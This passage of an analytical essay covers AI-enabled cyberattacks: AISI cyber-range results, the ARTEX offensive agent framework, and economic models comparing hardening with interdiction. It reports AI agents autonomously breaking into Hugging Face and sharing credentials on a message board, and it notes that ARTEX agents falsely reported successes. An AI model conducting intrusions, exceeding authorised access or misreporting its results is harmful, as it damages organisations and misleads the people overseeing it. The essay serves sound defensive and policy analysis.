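AI can also raise the profit per victim. Ordinary ransomware locks files and demands payment, treating all victims alike because studying each one would take too much human time. Carlini and colleagues had language models search half a million emails from 150 employees of the energy company Enron. The models found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool, with fewer false alarms. They also found an executive's affair that a blackmailer could use. The search cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool, and they estimate it would be profitable if a password was worth more than about 40 cents.

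In 2025 Carlini and colleagues expected AI to help attackers mainly against easy targets, because models were still worse than experts at finding and exploiting flaws. Results from 2026 suggest that AI can now help against harder targets too.

### What an attempt costs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models on simulated company networks. In April 2026 it reported that Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview was the first to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. According to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a later version in 6 of 10.

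AISI then built harder networks. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest, which has stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 of its completed runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost per success of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which took about 15 hours, and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, which took about 43 hours.

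Suppose an attempt that costs $168 has only a 1 percent chance of succeeding against a real firm. The attempt is profitable on average if success is worth more than $16,800. If a human team charged $20,000 for an attempt with the same chance, success would have to be worth more than $2 million.

Real attacks may cost more than the test suggests, because AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make these models refuse such requests, nobody was watching the network or responding, and a configuration error let the models start further inside than AISI intended. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization, but that the newest models could possibly, and "perhaps likely", break into some share of British company networks on their own. AISI calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in The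 Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*, 2026).

Criminals can attack cheaply without the best models. ARTEX, an open-source program released in July 2026, connects a language model of the user's choice to hacking tools and divides an intrusion among several AI agents. In a laboratory test by the Dutch cybersecurity center, it took over an outdated server in 35 minutes for €2, according to YAC News' *AI tool ARTEX hacked GitLab in 35 minutes, Dutch NCSC says* (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*, the security company Check Point found attackers running large campaigns for a few hundred dollars, although the agents still failed and reported false successes.

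Some attackers do not pay for the computing they use. The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* describes a campaign, detected by Amazon, in which attackers used stolen access to AI models to search for more access to steal.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework* reports that Microsoft found ARTEX introduces no new attack techniques. Known precautions should therefore still work against it, but firms that never took them remain vulnerable.

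### Many strikes at once

The usual reasons for assuming a single strike are that several are hard to coordinate and that the attacker may be caught. AI weakens both, because one operator can direct many agents and loses almost nothing if one is caught. Murphy and Stone add that investigators identify attackers by reused code, working hours and personal habits, but AI agents can write new code and work around the clock.

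Attackers already use AI to target many organizations quickly. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reports that one group aimed ARTEX at more than 200 organizations in under two weeks. The security company CrowdStrike confirmed that the intruders were active inside nine of them, less than 5 percent. The Vanguard USA, also citing CrowdStrike, says the group breached about 140, so its success rate is uncertain. A human operator directed the campaign, and a Google researcher said there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking.

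In July 2026, during an OpenAI security evaluation, OpenAI agents acting without human direction broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Vauda reports in *Failure got cheap* that the attack took 17,600 recorded actions, most of which achieved nothing. The agents shared credentials and techniques on an improvised message board.

Attackers can also harm more organizations than they strike directly. According to the FBI, attackers who used ARTEX against customers of one cloud backup service gained access to the systems of more than 2,250 other organizations. Such contagion gives an owner a reason to care about its suppliers' security even if deflection no longer matters.

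### Less time to respond

In Powell's game, the defender arranges its defenses before the attacker looks at them. The timing is less favorable to the defender when a new software flaw is published, because attackers can start building an exploit just as defenders start installing the patch. Healey (2026), in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past*, reports that the gap between publication and the first confirmed attack has shrunk from ten months to three hours in five years, while organizations take 243 days on average to install patches. These figures aren't directly comparable, since the first attack anywhere is weak evidence of when the average firm will face one.

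Slow repairs caused harm even before AI. In 2017, the WannaCry attack spread through a flaw that Microsoft had repaired two months earlier. That same year, the credit agency Equifax overlooked an outdated application, and intruders stole records on about 148 million Americans before it noticed them 76 days later. AI gives attackers more such chances because it helps them turn a published description of a flaw into an exploit faster. Murphy and Stone report that one of them did this for several serious flaws within hours, using a model that is now far behind the best.

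Intruders also move faster once they have chosen a target. In several ARTEX cases, Microsoft saw them gain privileged access in under three hours. The NCSC now advises organizations to install patches within hours, not days. A defender who cannot do that needs protection that works before anyone knows about the flaw, such as barriers between systems or fewer machines connected to the internet.

### Is a thousand copies the same as a thousand attempts?

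Small chances of success add up quickly when attempts are independent, as in a series system, but copies of one model share the same training and tend to miss the same flaws. Suppose only 10 percent of systems contain a flaw the model can find, and each copy finds that flaw one time in ten. A single copy succeeds 1 percent of the time, but further copies add less than independent attempts would.

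| Copies attacking one system | Chance of success if attempts are independent | Chance of success if copies share blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 10% |

In the last column, copies beyond the first few dozen add almost nothing against the same system, so the attacker gains more by sending them to attack other systems. Across 1,000 such systems, it still breaks into about 100. Shared blind spots therefore protect an owner whose system has none of the flaws the model can find, but they don't protect the owners as a group.

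AISI's results show both patterns. On Zero Energy, each model either always succeeded or never did, so extra copies would have made no difference. On The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview first succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If those attempts were independent, five copies would have had an 83 percent chance of at least one success.

An AI model that fails dozens of times at an exploit may still succeed if an attacker runs enough copies. Vauda cites a joint British and American assessment in which Kimi K3, a Chinese model, failed all 41 attempts at the most serious kind of exploit. A model with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt would fail 41 times in a row about two-thirds of the time, but 300 independent copies, each trying once, would have a 95 percent chance of at least one success. Similarly, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model solved none of the challenges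 in the hardest category, but it might solve some with many more attempts.

Copies that share what they learn can also achieve more than the same number working separately. Suppose an intrusion takes five steps, and a copy manages each step one time in ten. A copy working alone completes all five once in 100,000 tries, so the chance that at least one of 100 separate copies succeeds is about 0.1 percent. If the 100 copies attempt each step together and all move on when one succeeds, they almost always complete the intrusion. This is why the messages among the agents in the Hugging Face attack matter, and why a defender benefits so much from one step that no copy can manage.

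### What still holds the attacker back

Failed attempts can warn the defender. Suppose each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and each failure has a 5 percent chance of alerting a defender who then immediately shuts the attacker out. An attacker who tries one copy at a time gets in only 17 percent of the time, however many copies it has. If the defender instead takes a day to react and the attacker launches 100 independent attempts in the first hour, the chance rises to 63 percent.

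Defenders may also miss the warning. Irregular expects the volume of alerts to overwhelm human analysts, and Microsoft notes that ARTEX users can vary details such as the source address, which makes their activity harder to recognize. In Vauda's account, Hugging Face said that thousands of failed actions had hidden the successful path. AISI's test doesn't show whether this happens, because nobody was there to respond to an alert.

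An attacker who breaks in may still struggle to profit. WannaCry caused more than $4 billion in losses, but its victims paid only about $250,000 in ransom. An attacker who wants money may decide that such a small return isn't worth the risk. Low profits don't deter attackers who want to cause damage, though, and the tailored demands that Carlini and colleagues describe could make ransoms easier to collect.

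AI copies cannot physically carry a bomb, so the port and the monument face much the same attackers as before, except where computers control their equipment. AI has made progress in attacking such equipment. Yellow reports that Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts. Healey expects long, covert spying against determined defenders to remain difficult even with AI.

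### Defenders can run copies too

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collects nine arguments that computer conflict favors attackers and nine that it favors defenders. For example, an attacker needs only one success, but a defender chooses which systems to build and can watch its own network. Lohn considers how AI might change each argument, lists 44 expected effects, and concludes that there is no single answer to how AI will shift the balance.

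Murphy and Stone describe a result by Garfinkel and Dafoe that more effort by both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender. Suppose a system has ten flaws, any one of which lets an attacker break in, and each side independently finds the same share of them. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. If both find 10 percent, the attacker has a 61 percent chance of holding at least one unrepaired flaw. At 50 percent the chance is 94 percent, but at 99 percent it falls to 9 percent, because the defender has repaired nearly every flaw. A defender that still finds only 10 percent when attackers find 90 percent is almost certain to be breached.

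Shared blind spots help a defender that moves first. If it searches its own software with the model attackers will use and repairs what the model finds, the attackers' copies will have much less to discover. The defender may have some months to do this. The NCSC cites AISI's estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best models by four to six months, and it expects open-weight models to reach abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027.

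Finding a flaw protects nobody until the owner installs the repair. Murphy and Stone note that software makers already repair most reported flaws in time, and that many attacks succeed because customers delay installing the repairs. Healey expects AI defenses to benefit mainly the "security one percent", meaning organizations with large budgets and mature security teams, and those protected by big AI companies and platforms. Industrial equipment, hospital devices and home routers usually lack that protection.

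## What would resilience alone cost against AI attackers?

A resilience-only defense hardens targets and restores the ones that fall but does no interdiction, so it has to withstand every attack that AI copies can launch. The earlier calculation of the cost of hardening every target assumed that the attacker had one strike, but it extends easily to many.

### The bill for many strikes

Suppose the attacker strikes k of N identical targets at the same time and the losses add up. Each target is worth V, a unit of hardening costs c, and each target gets x units. The defender wants to minimize

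Ncx + kVp(x),

where p is the hardening curve. It should still harden every target equally, because the attacker strikes the softest ones first. On the exponential curve, the best x is ln(kV/(Nc)) and the expected loss is Nc, however large k is. On the curve 1/(1+x), the best x is √(kV/(Nc)) − 1 and the expected loss is √(Nc × kV), which grows with k.

The table uses 1,000 targets worth $1 billion each and a price of $1 million per unit. These figures and both curves are illustrative.

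| Simultaneous strikes | Spending, exponential curve | Expected loss | Spending, curve 1/(1+x) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $1 billion | 0 | $1 billion |
| 10 | $2.3 billion | $1 billion | $2.2 billion | $3.2 billion |
| 100 | $4.6 billion | $1 billion | $9.0 billion | $10 billion |
| 1,000 | $6.9 billion | $1 billion | $30.6 billion | $31.6 billion |

Without any hardening, 1,000 strikes would cost $1 trillion, so hardening is worth the money on either curve. On the exponential curve, the defender responds to a tenfold increase in strikes by cutting vulnerability tenfold, which takes another 2.3 units per target. On the reciprocal curve, that cut would take about ten times the spending, so the defender makes a smaller cut and expects to lose about 32 targets to 1,000 strikes, compared with one on the exponential curve.

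A loss of $1 billion per target is high but has happened. *Who Pays?*, a report from the think tank CSIS, puts Equifax's short-term costs after its data breach at $221.5 million and its legal settlements at $575 million to $700 million. A court also ordered Equifax to spend at least $1 billion on better security. Most firms would lose far less. If each of the 1,000 targets were worth $10 million, hardening would not be worth its cost unless the attacker could make more than 100 strikes at once.

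### The price of forgoing interdiction

If the authorities could cut the number of strikes from 1,000 to 100, perhaps by closing attackers' accounts or taking away their computing power, spending plus expected loss would fall from $7.9 billion to $5.6 billion on the exponential curve and from $62.2 billion to $19.0 billion on the reciprocal one. Relying on resilience alone, without such interdiction, would therefore cost an extra $2.3 billion in the first case and $43 billion in the second.

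On the exponential curve, stopping nine strikes in ten is worth $2.3 billion at every scale in the table. On the reciprocal curve, it is worth $4.3 billion against an attacker who would otherwise make 10 strikes and $13.7 billion against one who would make 100. The case for interdiction therefore grows with the number of AI copies only if hardening has sharply diminishing returns.

Only the average number of strikes matters in the model, so stopping 90 percent of campaigns entirely is as good as stopping 90 percent of the strikes in every campaign. But a defender who could not survive a full campaign would prefer to reduce the strikes in every campaign.

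If the targets belong to separate owners, each owner saves an average of $2.3 million or $43 million whether or not it helps pay for the interdiction. Owners have the same reason to free ride as the islanders with their dikes, so a government would probably have to pay.

### When one success is fatal

Resilience costs much more if a single successful attack is a catastrophe. Suppose the attacker makes k independent tries, and the defender of the same 1,000 targets wants the chance that at least one succeeds to be 1 percent. Each target's vulnerability then has to fall to about 1 percent divided by k.

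| Independent tries | Vulnerability allowed | Spending, exponential curve | Spending, curve 1/(1+x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | $6.9 billion | $1.0 trillion |
| 100 | 0.01% | $9.2 billion | $9.9 trillion |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | $11.5 billion | $99.5 trillion |

On the reciprocal curve, the defender would do better to accept more risk. If the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the defender's best plan against 100 tries is to spend $261 billion, which leaves a 32 percent chance of disaster. Against 1,000 tries, any amount of hardening costs more than it saves, so the defender spends nothing. On the exponential curve, the defender would spend $13.8 billion against 1,000 tries and reduce the chance of disaster to 0.1 percent. AI copies that share blind spots count as fewer independent tries, which lowers all of these figures.

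Which curve is more accurate depends partly on how many ways in an attacker has. *Core Collapse* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, describes the problem as layers and paths. If an attacker gets past each of three layers 10 percent of the time, 0.1 percent of attacks get through all three, so along one path each layer helps as much as the exponential curve implies. But an attacker who can try 100 such paths succeeds 9.5 percent of the time.

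In the Alliance's example, an attack on a company's database succeeds one time in a billion by the direct path and 0.045 percent of the time through a developer's personal computer. Spending more on layers around the database would therefore achieve almost nothing. The Alliance based these probabilities on practitioners' experience and did not measure them.

### Faster recovery and shared repairs

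The formulas depend on the number of strikes, k, and the loss from each successful strike, V, only through their product kV. Halving the loss per successful strike therefore saves as much as halving the number of strikes. It saves $0.7 billion on the exponential curve and, against 1,000 strikes, $18.5 billion on the reciprocal curve. In the reciprocal case, the defender hardens less and expects to lose 45 targets instead of 32, but each loss is half as large. The saving requires enough capacity to restore all 45 at once.

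A repair that every target can use changes the total cost more. In the earlier example of a shared design, each unit of hardening costs $5 million to develop and $10,000 to install per target. The total for 1,000 strikes is $182 million on the exponential curve and $7.7 billion on the reciprocal one. The cost of forgoing interdiction drops to $35 million and $5.3 billion, respectively.

This is the strongest argument for resilience alone, but it fails if the attacker knows of a hidden flaw in the shared design. If the chance of that is 5 percent, as before, the expected loss from 1,000 strikes is $50 billion, and no spending on the design reduces it. Cutting the strikes to 100 would save $45 billion of that on either curve. A thousand separate designs, each with its own 5 percent chance of a known flaw, would have the same expected loss, but the defender would lose about 50 targets instead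 of risking all 1,000 at once.

### How many strikes can an attacker launch?

Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that the shortage of skilled attackers described earlier is also the main reason cyberattacks have not achieved strategic results. The think tank CNAS (2025) notes that a sophisticated attack takes months of planning and thousands of hours of labor. If AI removes these limits, k could be large.

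Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* gives a reason to expect a smaller one. An attacker who uses AI to send more scam emails finds it harder and harder to find good recipients, and one collecting vulnerable devices eventually runs out of easy ones. Each new attack is then worth less than the one before, even if it costs almost nothing.

Hardening can also reduce k by making strikes unprofitable, but this is expensive when attempts are cheap. Suppose a successful strike earns the attacker $1 million. If each attempt costs $20,000, the defender can end the attacks by reducing every target's vulnerability to just under 2 percent. That costs $3.9 billion on the exponential curve or $49 billion on the reciprocal one, in each case less than the total bill for 1,000 strikes. If each attempt costs $168, as in the earlier example, vulnerability must fall below 0.017 percent. That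 costs $8.7 billion or about $6 trillion, in each case more than the total bill for 1,000 strikes.

### Finding flaws or repairing faster

A defender can also choose between finding flaws before attackers do and ending break-ins quickly. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) studies this choice for attacks on a single AI system, such as a malicious instruction hidden in a document that an AI assistant reads. The defender first pays for a rate of discovery and a rate of repair. The attacker sees both rates, then decides how hard to search for a flaw.

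The attacker finds a flaw before the defender with a probability equal to its share of the total search rate, and then profits until the defender repairs the system. Majumdar and Chavan prove that the attacker gives up when the defender's discovery rate multiplied by its repair rate reaches a threshold. The threshold is the attacker's gain per unit of time, multiplied by its search productivity and divided by its cost of effort. If AI halves that cost, the defender has to double the product of its two rates to keep the attacker away.

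In their numerical example, the discovery and repair rates both start at 1, a unit of discovery costs 0.6, a unit of repair costs 1.2, and the defender loses 8 for each unit of time that a break-in lasts. When attacking costs 1 per unit of effort, the threshold is 4, and deterrence costs about 1.6 by their formulas. When attacking costs an eighth as much, the threshold is 32 and deterrence would cost 7.8. The defender then does better to let the attacks continue and spend only on repair, raising the repair rate to 2.40. The attacker succeeds 73 percent of the time, but the defender's spending and losses total 4.10. A defender who could pay only for discovery would face a total of 6.57.

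Repair helps so much here because the loss grows with the length of the break-in, so it would help far less against an attacker who copies a secret in the first minute. Majumdar and Chavan's numbers are illustrative. Their model has only one system, so it does not show how a defender should divide repair staff among many.

Testing takes far fewer rounds when each repair covers related attacks. If a system has 1,000 possible attacks and each round of testing picks one at random, finding and repairing them all one by one takes about 7,500 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten families of 100 and one repair covers a whole family, it takes about 29 rounds.

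### Sharing warnings

Defenders of many targets can also learn from attacks on one another. Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models a defender with N attack surfaces, meaning separate places where an attacker might get in. In his strictest case, the defender's capacity to process warnings is fixed, so each new surface gets a thinner share. He then compares how much one more unit of AI helps each side. The ratio of the attacker's gain to the defender's, before either has invested, is

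R × N / (1 + γ(N − 1)),

where R is the ratio for a single surface and γ is the extent to which a warning on one surface helps detection on the others, from 0 to 1.

Suppose R is 0.1, so that on one surface a unit of AI helps the defender ten times as much as the attacker. With 100 surfaces and no sharing of warnings, the ratio rises to 10 and the attacker has the advantage. With full sharing, the ratio stays at 0.1. If each surface gets a tenth of the value of the others' warnings, the ratio is 0.92, and the defender keeps a slight advantage however many surfaces there are.

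The paper's title refers to a second effect. Attackers use their AI to adapt to whatever defenses they meet, so each unit of defense loses some of its value, and a heavily defended system gives them more reason to try. The ratio therefore moves against the defender as it invests more.

Bono argues that elaborate attacks across many surfaces leave connected traces, so a defender that links its warnings well can push attackers back to simpler methods. Attackers after a very valuable target, such as those working for a state, would change tactics rather than give up.

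Bono also argues that firms spend too much on pushing attackers toward others and too little on sharing warnings, although he does not derive this from the formal model. The overspending comes from the security race, which ends if AI lets attackers strike every firm. Firms would still share too little, because a firm that shares a warning gets only part of the benefit. Bono takes the amount of sharing as given and does not model its cost, so his result cannot show whether sharing is cheaper than interdiction.

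### Detection or prevention

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve researchers writing in a personal capacity, propose a rule for dividing a security budget between detection and prevention. They define prevention as removing a dangerous capability or connection in advance, for example by withdrawing an AI agent's authority to make payments. Detection reduces ordinary losses that a firm can recover from, but in their model it also drives a strategic attacker toward channels the firm cannot watch, where the damage is irreversible.

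With a budget of 1, of which the defender spends D on detection, the total risk in their numerical example is

exp(−D) + λ(1 + D) exp(−2(1 − D)).

The first term is the recoverable loss, the second is the catastrophic loss, and λ measures the attacker's capability. When λ is 1, the best plan puts about a quarter of the budget into detection. Once λ reaches 2.463, it puts the whole budget into prevention. When λ is 3.7, an even split would raise the total risk from 1.50 to 2.65.

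The exact threshold depends on untested assumptions. If the budget were 2 instead of 1, the threshold would be 18.2, so a richer defender would keep some detection against a far stronger attacker. The rule also depends on assuming that detection does not help against catastrophic attacks and makes them worse. If detection had no effect on them, the threshold would rise only to 3.7. Detection here means watching one's own systems, so the rule does not apply to the choice of whether to stop attackers before they arrive.

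In an example from Nagaraj and Lee, dividing a network into 16 isolated segments cuts the reach of an infection from 80 percent of the network to 5 percent if the attacker has only one way in. An attacker who enters all 16 segments reaches 80 percent again. Segments therefore protect against many AI copies striking at once only if each is separately hard to enter, with its own passwords and suppliers.

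### Does scale favor attackers first and defenders later?

Garfinkel and Dafoe found in 2019 that more effort by both sides helps attackers first and defenders later. Murphy and Stone attribute this to two features of computer security. An attacker can use any flaw that the defender has missed, and a fixed system has a finite number of flaws. The two sides rarely find the same flaws when investment is low, but the defender can find nearly all of them when it is high.

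If each side independently finds a share f of n flaws, the attacker holds at least one unrepaired flaw with probability

1 − (1 − f(1 − f))ⁿ.

This chance peaks when each side finds half of the flaws, whatever n is, but the larger n is, the more of the flaws both sides must find before it becomes small. In the earlier example with ten flaws, it fell to 9 percent once both sides found 99 percent of them. With 1,000 flaws, the attacker would still be almost certain to hold a flaw the defender missed when both sides found 99 percent, and they would have to find 99.99 percent before the chance fell below 10 percent.

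The same reasoning gives a hardening curve. If the attacker finds all 1,000 flaws and the defender finds a share 1 − exp(−x) by spending x, then spending five units leaves the system 99.9 percent vulnerable. Spending seven units leaves it 60 percent vulnerable, nine units 12 percent, and 11.5 units 1 percent. A firm that spends half of what it needs gets almost no protection. On this curve, the defender of the 1,000 targets would spend $13.8 billion against 1,000 strikes, twice as much as on the plain exponential curve.

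Murphy and Stone add that the argument simplifies real attacks, some of which need several flaws at once, and that systems keep changing. New features, new staff and even repairs can introduce flaws. Majumdar and Chavan prove that if the number of possible attacks is fixed, a defender who keeps testing and never loses an earlier repair eventually blocks them all. If the number keeps growing, the defender still eventually blocks each particular attack, but some may remain unblocked at any given moment.

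### The dispute over resilience alone

Some researchers expect AI to help defenders more than attackers. Bono cites Chad Heitzenrater of the RAND Corporation, who argued in 2025 that AI may reduce attackers' advantage under the right conditions. Bono presents his own model as a formal version of that claim. In it, defenders gain when attackers' AI does little to erode defenses and when warnings travel well between surfaces. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) finds that AI may make defense fundamentally stronger in the longer term if investment and coordination continue. Its press release, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), lists what has to improve across society in the meantime, including software quality, speed of response and threat information sharing.

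In the model with k strikes, this optimism depends on which curve applies. Suppose AI multiplies the number of strikes by ten, from 100 to 1,000, and also cuts the price of a unit of hardening by 90 percent. These equal gains for both sides lower the defender's total bill from $5.6 billion to $1.0 billion on the exponential curve, but raise it slightly on the reciprocal curve, from $19.0 billion to $19.9 billion.

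The opposite view, that resilience alone is unaffordable, depends on the reciprocal curve and on losses that nobody can absorb. Protecting only 1,000 targets would cost the $30.6 billion in the first table, about a seventh of the $213 billion that, according to Murphy and Stone, the world was expected to spend on cybersecurity in 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance comes close to this view when it warns that defenders cannot count on patching flaws faster than attackers exploit them. However, it recommends a different kind of hardening, with stronger boundaries that remove whole attack paths at once, and it expects defenders to come out ahead eventually.

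Interdiction may also be hard to sustain. The National Academies judge that limits on access to advanced models and export controls on AI hardware may slow the spread of offensive abilities but are unlikely to last. Suppose an attacker would make 1,000 strikes spread evenly over ten years, and these limits stopped nine in ten of them for only the first three years. The attacker would still make 730 strikes. The limits would be worth $0.3 billion on the exponential curve or $9.2 billion on the reciprocal one, compared with $2.3 billion and $43 billion if they lasted all ten years. These figures leave out the benefit of whatever defenders could repair in those three years, which may be larger.

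The table assumes that one defender buys the best amount of hardening for every target, but some owners won't pay for it, which is a problem for both sides of the dispute. Murphy and Stone point out that companies tend to increase security spending sharply only after a successful attack, and contagion gives them a further reason to spend too little. In a simulated network of 200 firms, Nagaraj and Lee found that requiring a minimum level of prevention from each firm, set higher for firms that could infect more of the others, cut expected harm by 39 percent. Interdiction would not remove the need for such rules, because even if it stopped nine strikes in ten, the defender of the 1,000 targets would still have to spend $4.6 billion on hardening under the exponential curve or $9 billion under the reciprocal one.
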